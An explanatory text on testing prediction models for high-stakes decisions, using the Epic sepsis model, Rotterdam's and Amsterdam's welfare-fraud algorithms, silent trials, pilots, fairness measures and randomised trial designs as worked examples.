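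In hospitals, the baseline is what staff notice without the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that the hospital software company Epic Systems built to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They checked whether it gave a high score before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, since staff gain little from a warning after that point. Its AUC across four health systems was 0.80 to 0.90 on this test, slightly below the 0.82 to 0.92 it achieved when they counted warnings up to the onset of sepsis. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted, depending on the site.

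### How the base rate changes the result

The earlier example model, which correctly classifies 80% of positives and 80% of negatives, looks much better on a test set where more than 7% of cases are positive.

| Base rate | Right flags per 10,000 cases | Wrong flags per 10,000 cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| 7% | 560 | 1,860 | 23% |
| 21% | 1,680 | 1,580 | 52% |
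| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |

Many test sets have a 50% base rate. Developers often add extra positives when the outcome is rare, to give the model enough examples to learn from. An archive may also consist largely of people someone already suspected. In Rotterdam, about half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the random sample. On data like Rotterdam's training set, 80% of the flags from the model in the table would be correct, but across the city only 52% would be.

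Testers can correct for this by using the real base rate to calculate the share of flags that are correct. The correction assumes that the model will catch the same share of guilty people and clear the same share of innocent people in regular use as it did in testing. That may be wrong if innocent people who attracted suspicion differ from innocent people in general.

A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when a condition is rare, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the Epic model had its highest AUC of the four sites, 0.92, but only 20% of its flags were right because just 1.8% of the hospital visits in the test involved sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flags were right because 6.4% of visits involved sepsis. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as it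 was in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been right.

### Stress tests

An average over the whole archive can hide conditions in which the model fails. Stress tests create or isolate those conditions.

The developer builds the model on cases up to a certain date, and the tester runs it only on later ones. A drop in performance shows that the model relied on patterns that have since changed, and indicates early on roughly how much drift to expect in use. Splitting the archive at random would hide the drop, because both sets would contain old and new cases.

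*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why a medical model may perform differently in a new hospital, including its patients, information systems and the way staff work. The right threshold may also differ between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Epic model needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

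**Subgroups.** The tester calculates the results separately by age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics, to find errors that don't show up in the average. The findings can depend on the measure used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools generally comparable across racial groups, but the review compared how often predictions came true, not how often each group was wrongly flagged.

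The tester deletes input values or replaces them with wrong ones, such as the false zeros that reached Allegheny County's child-abuse model, to see whether the system warns its users or displays an ordinary-looking score. The developer of Epic's sepsis model advises disregarding scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score before sepsis began.

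A tester can score the same file twice, changing only one feature, such as the person's sex. Any difference in the score comes from that input. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 article reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood, give the example of two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so this kind of test can underestimate discrimination. Someone's ethnicity may also have affected their address, schooling and arrest record, all of which stay the same in the altered file.

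A team led by Alexander D'Amour at Google trained copies of the same models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test data but differed in stress tests, for example on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. If copies of a decision-support model differ in this way, a good average score is little help in predicting how the copy on sale will behave in unusual conditions.

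To test for deliberate gaming, the tester acts as someone who wants a particular score and changes only the inputs that person could change without altering the underlying facts. A benefit claimant might leave an optional question blank, or a caseworker might enter a different code to avoid a mandatory review. If small changes like these move many cases across the threshold, the model's accuracy is likely to fall once people learn how it works.

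Some newer tools use a large language model to read free text, such as a caseworker's notes. To test such a tool, the tester writes the same facts in several ways, varying the order, tone and spelling, and counts how often the recommendation changes. If it changes often, two people in the same situation could be treated differently because different caseworkers wrote their notes.

### The Epic sepsis model

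Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan then tested the model independently on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUC of 0.63. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so MedCity News (2021) was wrong to describe the result as classifying 63% of patients correctly.

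Errors at the alert threshold are more informative. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments, cites earlier findings that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At a base rate of 7%, 1,000 hospitalisations would include 70 cases of sepsis. The model would raise about 190 alerts, 23 of them correct, and miss 47 cases.

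Epic's results and Michigan's differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the results also differed because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a prediction could be counted as accurate when it only repeated the doctor's suspicion.

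Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses, but the model was already missing two thirds of sepsis cases.

Later tests supported the Michigan result on average but showed wide variation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in separate validations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Another hospital therefore could not use Michigan's result to predict how the model would perform there.

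Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters. The second had a higher AUC at every site. With both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the second version's flags were right, against 7% to 14% for the first. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

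These percentages count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold had triggered an alert, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

The comparison used data from after the second version went live, so its alerts may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large effect less likely. The comparison also involved a form of selective labels, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If staff missed a patient's sepsis, the researchers would have counted a correct warning as a false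 positive.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Officials ranked people by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The label "fraud" included unintentional breaches of the rules, so a high score could mean that someone was likely to make a mistake on a form.

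Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city. It also got the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the source code of some charts. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

The reporters counted the top 10% of scores as flagged and made two kinds of comparison. They first compared the people in the data as they were, which showed which groups the model flagged more often. They then copied the whole dataset and changed one characteristic for everyone, which showed how much that characteristic mattered by itself. Parents' share of the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that tend to go with being a parent, such as a past relationship.

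Language had a larger effect. With everything else unchanged, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. When the reporters combined characteristics, they found that a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one with the opposite characteristics.

The training data had problems that a tester could have found without running the model. Age was by far the most important input, and young people received higher scores. But the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The city also admitted it did not know what the code "0" meant in the language field, even though the model flagged people with that code disproportionately often.

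Lighthouse Reports could show which groups came under more suspicion. However, it did not have the fraud labels, so it could not compare error rates between groups or check whether people with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Some of its altered files also described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child.

Rotterdam had tested the model's accuracy and found it 50% better than selecting people at random. If that means investigations found a breach 50% more often, about 315 of every 1,000 people flagged had broken a rule, compared with 210 of every 1,000 chosen at random. Nearly 700 of those flagged would have faced an investigation, which could include a home visit, without having done anything wrong.

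The city's code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged people disproportionately by age, sex, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Other internal assessments later found bias. Rotterdam says it changed the model's inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021 when it could not remove the bias. Lighthouse Reports needed only the model and a set of files to make its comparisons, and the city had both before it investigated anyone.

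### How people will use the output

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the gains from their model on the assumption that the court follows it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar simulation by Stevenson and Doleac for a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. If judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. In practice, judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and their departures tended to lengthen sentences for Black defendants.

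A tester could not have used cases that judges decided before the tool existed to predict those departures. Records from another court that already uses the tool help somewhat, but that court has different judges, local rules and training. Similarly, a hospital that tests a sepsis model on old records can work out that nurses will get 21 to 35 alerts for each real case, but not whether they will still check the patient after dismissing the first twenty.

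## Running the model on live cases: silent trials and pilots

Tests on archived cases use finished files, but in daily use files are incomplete, computers are slow and new patients may differ from earlier ones. Testers therefore also run the model on cases as they arrive, usually in two steps. The first is a silent trial, in which the model scores live cases but the people deciding them never see its output. The second is a live pilot, in which the output is shown to them for a limited time and affects real decisions.

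### How to run a silent trial

The testers first freeze the model by fixing its version, inputs and threshold until the trial ends. If a developer adjusts the model halfway through, the results combine the performance of two models. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for silent trials of models that analyse tissue slides. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a gene mutation from a tissue image. The software stores the model's version with every score and recognises slides it has already processed, so it doesn't count them twice.

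It also records cases that the model failed to score. A model can be accurate on every slide it reads and still be of little use if many slides are unavailable or the results arrive too late for the doctor to use. Campanella and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of eligible cases that the system finds, how often it fails and how long it takes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a count of how often patients are of a kind the model does not support.

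Hiding the output keeps the model from changing the outcomes testers use to judge it. If a nurse sees a sepsis alert and the patient gets antibiotics early, the sepsis may never develop, and a useful alert will look like a false positive. The testers should also hide the output from anyone who helps establish the true outcome, since a specialist who knows the score may be inclined to agree with it.

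Some true outcomes become known without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that one children's hospital ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The model predicted on admission how long each child would stay, and the discharge date later showed the actual length of stay. Establishing the correct diagnosis takes more work when experts disagree. For such cases, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several specialists, further laboratory tests or, where available, what later happened to the patient.

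Testers also have to check cases the model did not flag, or they won't learn what it missed. A random sample is enough. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with a 7% base rate, the model left 7,580 unflagged, of which 140 were false negatives. Testers who checked 500 of these at random would expect to find about nine false negatives, and could scale this up to an estimate of 136 among all the unflagged cases. But a silent trial does not solve the problem of selective labels, because judges still detain some defendants while it runs.

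The testers should set the pass criteria before they see any results. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for tests on stored data that would also suit a silent trial. Each criterion has a threshold and a 95% confidence interval, and the verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose a hospital requires a model to catch at least 85% of true cases, and it catches 90 of the first 100. The interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the true rate could still be below 85% and the verdict is inconclusive. If the model went on to catch 360 of 400 in total, the interval would be about 87% to 93% and the model would pass.

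The trial must run long enough to collect enough cases and learn their outcomes. To estimate a 90% detection rate to within 5 percentage points, testers need about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 138 true cases. That requires about 2,000 cases in total at a base rate of 7%, and about 6,900 at 2%.

### The hydronephrosis trial

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. In many infants it goes away without treatment, but some need surgery, and doctors usually scan all infants with the condition every three to six months for several years. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from an ultrasound scan whether a kidney will need an operation. They had built it using 1,643 scans from 294 children at a Toronto hospital. On a random fifth of those scans, its AUC was 0.90.

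From August to December 2020, the clinic's doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the patients' scans. On 523 new scans, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. At the threshold the team had set to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery, the model now flagged every kidney.

The main cause of the model's poor performance was the file format. The archived images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so testing on a random split of the archive could not have exposed the problem. When Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.84 for the version that used images alone and 0.85 for the version that also used age and side. The team had first suspected a change in the patients. The new children were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and the obstruction was more often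 on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney had raised the AUC only to 0.51.

By then the team had used the 523 scans to find the fault and choose the fix, so they were no longer an independent test. The team retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. The version that used age and side had an AUC of 0.91, caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery (about 73 of 75) and cleared 54% of the others. It wrongly flagged about 293 kidneys, so only about one flag in five was right. Whether this is good enough depends on what a flag leads to, since an extra scan does much less harm than an unnecessary operation.

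Some of the subgroup results rest on very few cases. The model caught all the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six such scans. The decision to operate, which served as the true outcome, is also an imperfect measure. Hiding the model's output kept it from influencing the surgeons, but as Kwong and colleagues acknowledge, the decision still varies with the surgeon's judgement and patients' preferences.

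### Few silent trials check the clinical truth

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) screened 891 articles published since 2015 and found 75 that described a silent trial. Most reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what doctors at the site established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. A trial without this step can show that the system runs but provides only weak evidence that its outputs are correct.

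The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care, but an international group called CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is writing some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce the group in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argue that hospitals use silent trials too narrowly. A hospital can also use one to choose its threshold, check for unfairness among its own patients and ask patients what they think. In the Toronto team's survey of 44 families, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden wants silent trials to be a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

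### From silent trial to live pilot

Even a thorough silent trial cannot show whether the model improves decisions, because nobody acts on its output. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore says that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify going live. Before each step, it asks for acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, a written list of unresolved risks and a procedure for reversing the launch.

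Some problems appear only when staff start to use the output. Penda, a chain of Kenyan clinics, introduced a tool that shows clinicians red, yellow or green alerts during a visit. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), people watching the clinicians work found that slow computers were delaying the alerts, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

A pilot can also harm people, so testers need stopping criteria, results that will end it early. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting them before a limited rollout begins. A welfare office might decide to stop if more than half of the first 200 flags prove wrong. Without a limit, people who have spent years on the project will have to judge whether a bad result justifies stopping. The office should also decide how often to check the results. Testing accumulating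 results five times at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, though that may be acceptable if it helps catch real harm early.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do the first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's aims, set in advance, were to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. The city also forecast savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes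 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features excluded gender and nationality, and the city removed age after objections from its Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. The Council still wanted the project stopped, arguing in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

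After the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it really needed investigating, another investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

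The city's first test on recent applications came close to a silent trial. The model was run on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' description of this "pre-pilot", the experts re-investigated only flagged applications, so the test was better at finding wrong flags than missed cases. The experts could presumably also infer that the model had flagged every file they received, which can lead to automation bias. Including a random sample of unflagged applications would have helped with both problems.

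The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Four measures of fairness

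A model can wrongly flag one group "more often" in several senses. Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's results for the original model and calculated four measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | All flags ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
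| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ applicants who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Equal flag rates are called statistical parity. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The base rates, meaning the share of each group that needed investigating, can also be calculated from the table. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating. So about 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) did not need investigating, and 60% did. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation (13.70 / 25.86) gives 53% who did not need investigating and a base rate of 47%.

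Lighthouse Reports attributes these rates to the model before reweighting but does not state whether they describe the training and test data or the pre-pilot applications. The false positive shares differ by a factor of 1.29, which matches the 30% gap in the pre-pilot, but base rates near 50% are much closer to the training data than to cases in general, of which caseworkers flagged about 7%. The figures therefore show how the measures relate to each other but are a poor guide to how many of Amsterdam's applicants needed investigating. The higher base rate among non-Dutch applicants may also partly reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate and how they labelled the results.

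If *b* is the base rate, two equations connect the measures:

false positive share = (1 − *b*) × false positive rate

false positive share = flag rate × false discovery rate

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would face wrongful investigations in proportion to its size. If it had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, then by the first equation, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants who did not need investigating. If the city had instead equalised the false positive rate at 25.86%, the non-Dutch share would have fallen to 10.4%, and Dutch applicants would have faced more wrongful investigations relative to their group's size than non-Dutch applicants.

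Equalising both the share and the false discovery rate would also make the flag rates equal, by the second equation, but the false positive rates would still differ. All four measures can match only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags anyone wrongly. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 proof of a similar conflict between other fairness criteria.

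The equations rule out closing every gap at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A city still has to decide which remaining gap matters most, based on its values. Amsterdam rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure had more to do with the efficiency of the model's predictions than with the harm to vulnerable groups.

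### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain the standard method in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. Each case gets a weight equal to the expected share of cases with the same group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by their actual share in the data.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western applicants, of whom 470 were investigation-worthy, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, of whom 600 were. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 535 investigation-worthy applicants. The investigation-worthy Western cases get a weight of 535 / 470, or 1.14, and the non-Western ones 535 / 600, or 0.89. Among the remaining cases, the Western ones get 0.88 and the non-Western ones 1.16. After weighting, both groups have the same base rate, so the model is less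 likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs that a case needs investigation. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tried to correct for parenthood and later said it had not looked at that factor.

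In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting made the groups' false negative rates more alike, partly by making the model miss more true cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift. A missed case in health care can mean a patient goes untreated, but in welfare screening the greater worry is a wrongful investigation, so a tester there should check whether wrong flags have moved to another group.

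The Toronto team had tested its repaired model on new patients while its trial was still silent. Lighthouse Reports describes no second silent round in Amsterdam. The next new applications the reweighted model scored came from people the city could now actually investigate.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but started in April according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model led to more, and these were barely more likely than before to find something that warranted attention.

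The bias had also reversed from that of the original model. The reweighted model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own bias.

The city had trained the model on data in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications. That could explain the rise in investigations, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved it. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants may have changed since the earlier data was collected.

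Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, so women were wrongly flagged 22% more often. If the model treated the sexes equally, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, the city would have needed about 2,000 applications from each sex instead of 800.

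The accounts of the results conflict. openresearch.amsterdam reports that, in the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The inconclusive bias analysis is consistent with the small numbers, but the other two findings are hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' analysis, which found that the model flagged too many cases and that too many of the flags were wrong.

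### What the city could no longer compare

Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Both descriptions could have arisen because, according to the Algorithm Register, employees looked at applications after the model had sorted them. Flagged applications went to the enforcement department for a check, and the income support staff who handled the rest could still refer an application there. These checks are a human safeguard for the applicant, but they provide no independent record of whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

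The city could still compare the pilot with earlier months. But if more applications than usual contained errors that summer, any screening method would have led to more investigations. The city also could not tell whether caseworkers would have wrongly flagged even more women among the same applicants, because it had measured human bias before the pilot but did not measure it during the pilot.

Caseworkers could have kept screening a sample of applications without seeing the model's flag to provide a comparison, though this would have taken some staff time. Penda instead assigned clinicians at random to two groups. One group saw the tool's alerts, while for the other the tool ran in what Penda called "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given. Penda could then compare similar situations in both groups, and the random assignment made that comparison much stronger.

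### Was stopping a failure?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, Smart Check missed its main aims, and some people probably went through investigations they would otherwise have avoided. But the pilot did much of what a test should do. The city looked for bias, found it, limited the trial to a few months and ended it before making the model permanent. An official with the power to stop the project acted on the results. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its welfare model for years without running its own bias script.

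Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, disagreed that the pilot was a reasonable experiment. He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubted that the city should use past behaviour to judge applicants at all. No test result could settle that objection, because it is about whether to start. The Participation Council had raised a similar objection more than a year before the pilot.

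Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, instead wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. More data would have helped to separate a real bias from chance, but the city could have collected it in a silent trial, without investigating anyone because the model had flagged them.

The reason for stopping was also less precise than a stopping criterion should be. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot can provide that certainty, and caseworkers could not meet that standard either. A criterion such as "stop if the model wrongly flags any group at least 20% more often than caseworkers do" would have allowed a clear answer, but would have required the comparison that the city gave up.

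Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by ending it, the city also chose to return to the old screening, which it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

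## Designing a randomised trial of people working with the model

A randomised trial creates the comparison group that Amsterdam's pilot lacked. A computer randomly selects where staff see the model's output and where they work as before, and the testers compare what happens to people in the two groups. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, showing staff the output caused the difference.

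Such a trial tests a decision-maker working with the model in a particular place. Vasey (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, treats the users and their surroundings as defining parts of what is being tested. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. It matched specialists on a large set of past cases but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out.

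### How it differs from a drug trial

In a trial of a decision-support model, a doctor or judge receives the tool but a patient or defendant bears the outcome, whereas in a drug trial the researchers treat and measure the same person. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, conclude that because the model can help a patient only by changing what the doctor does, a trial that finds no benefit doesn't prove that the predictions are poor. The predictions may be good but presented to the doctor in an unhelpful way.

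Repeated use also makes these trials different from drug trials, in which one patient's pill doesn't change how the drug works in the next patient. A doctor who has seen 200 alerts may have come to trust the tool, grown tired of it or learned when it tends to be wrong, so she may respond to the next alert differently from a doctor seeing her first.

### Randomising cases, decision-makers or sites

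Randomising cases requires the fewest participants. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's scores for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. Because the same judge decided both kinds, a difference between them could not be explained by how strict or lenient the judge was. A random draw is safer than using odd and even numbers, because a clerk who knows the rule could influence which group a case falls into. However, the judge keeps switching between working with the scores and working without them, which would not happen in regular use.

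If the testers randomise decision-makers instead, each person uses the model either throughout the trial or not at all. This is much closer to regular use, but people differ, so the trial needs many of them. People in the two groups also affect each other. Colleagues share opinions of the tool, and if it leads half the doctors to send more patients to intensive care, the other half will find fewer free beds.

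Randomising whole hospitals or courthouses keeps the people using the model apart from the comparison group. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, recommends considering such designs because they may reduce "contamination", in which the tool also influences the comparison group. One version is the stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts without the model and the sites switch to it in random order. It suits an agency that cannot install software everywhere at once. But more sites use the model in later months, so the analysts have to separate its effect from other changes over time. In a crossover trial, each participant spends one period with the model and one without, and *PRIME 2.0* warns that what clinicians learn in one period may carry over into the next.

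Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 of them, individual decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, without the competition for limited resources, such as hospital beds, that occurs in practice.

### How one case affects the next

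The usual analysis of a case-randomised trial assumes that showing a score in one case has no effect on the judge's decisions in others. Such an effect is called spillover, and Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that it can bias the result in either direction.

A trial that randomises which of a judge's cases include a tool's score can underestimate the effect of regular use. People prefer to decide consistently, so a judge who sees the score only some of the time may largely ignore it. Suppose the tool recommends detention in 30 more cases per 100 than the judge would choose alone, and she follows it in 40% of disagreements when she sees it in half her cases, but in 60% when she sees it in all of them. The trial would measure 12 extra detentions per 100 cases (40% of 30), while regular use would produce 18.

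Now suppose that she tires of high-risk flags. She follows the tool in 40% of disagreements when she sees it in half her cases, but in only 30% when she sees it in all of them. The trial will again show 12 extra detentions, while regular use would produce 9. Raji and Liu also model a judge who loses trust as she sees the tool make mistakes, though this can only happen if she learns how cases turned out before she decides the next ones.

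The Dane County researchers looked for spillover and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the Dane County test could not have detected this kind, because it compared different orders of cases with and without scores but kept the overall share of cases with scores the same. A habit that depends on that share would look the same in any order. Wang and Baiocchi add that the original team acknowledged that its test might be too weak.

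Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate two trial designs, each with two judges. In the first, each judge saw scores in half their cases. In the second, one judge always saw scores and the other never did. The estimated effect of scores on decisions differed between the designs by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed formulas that Raji and Liu had chosen, so the figures show only how large the bias from randomising cases could be. Randomising judges avoids this bias, but a real trial would need many more than two, since any two judges would differ even without scores.

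### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Suppose a hospital runs a trial for six months and counts how often its doctors decide correctly in the final month.

| Doctors' use of the tool | Correct decisions in month 6 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time in month 6 | 83% |
| Every month from month 1 | 79% |
| Months 1 to 5, then without it in month 6 | 78% |

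The immediate effect is what the tool does for someone who has never used it before, here 83 − 80 = +3 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long use and first use, 79 − 83 = −4. The global effect compares constant use with no use, 79 − 80 = −1. The figure for first-time users cancels out when the first two effects are added, so it is always true that

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

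or in this case −1 = 3 + (−4). A hospital that tested the tool only on new users would adopt it and end up with slightly worse decisions.

The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with doctors who never had it. Here it is 78 − 80 = −2, which suggests that the doctors' skills declined while they were using the tool. A positive figure would mean that they had learned something from it.

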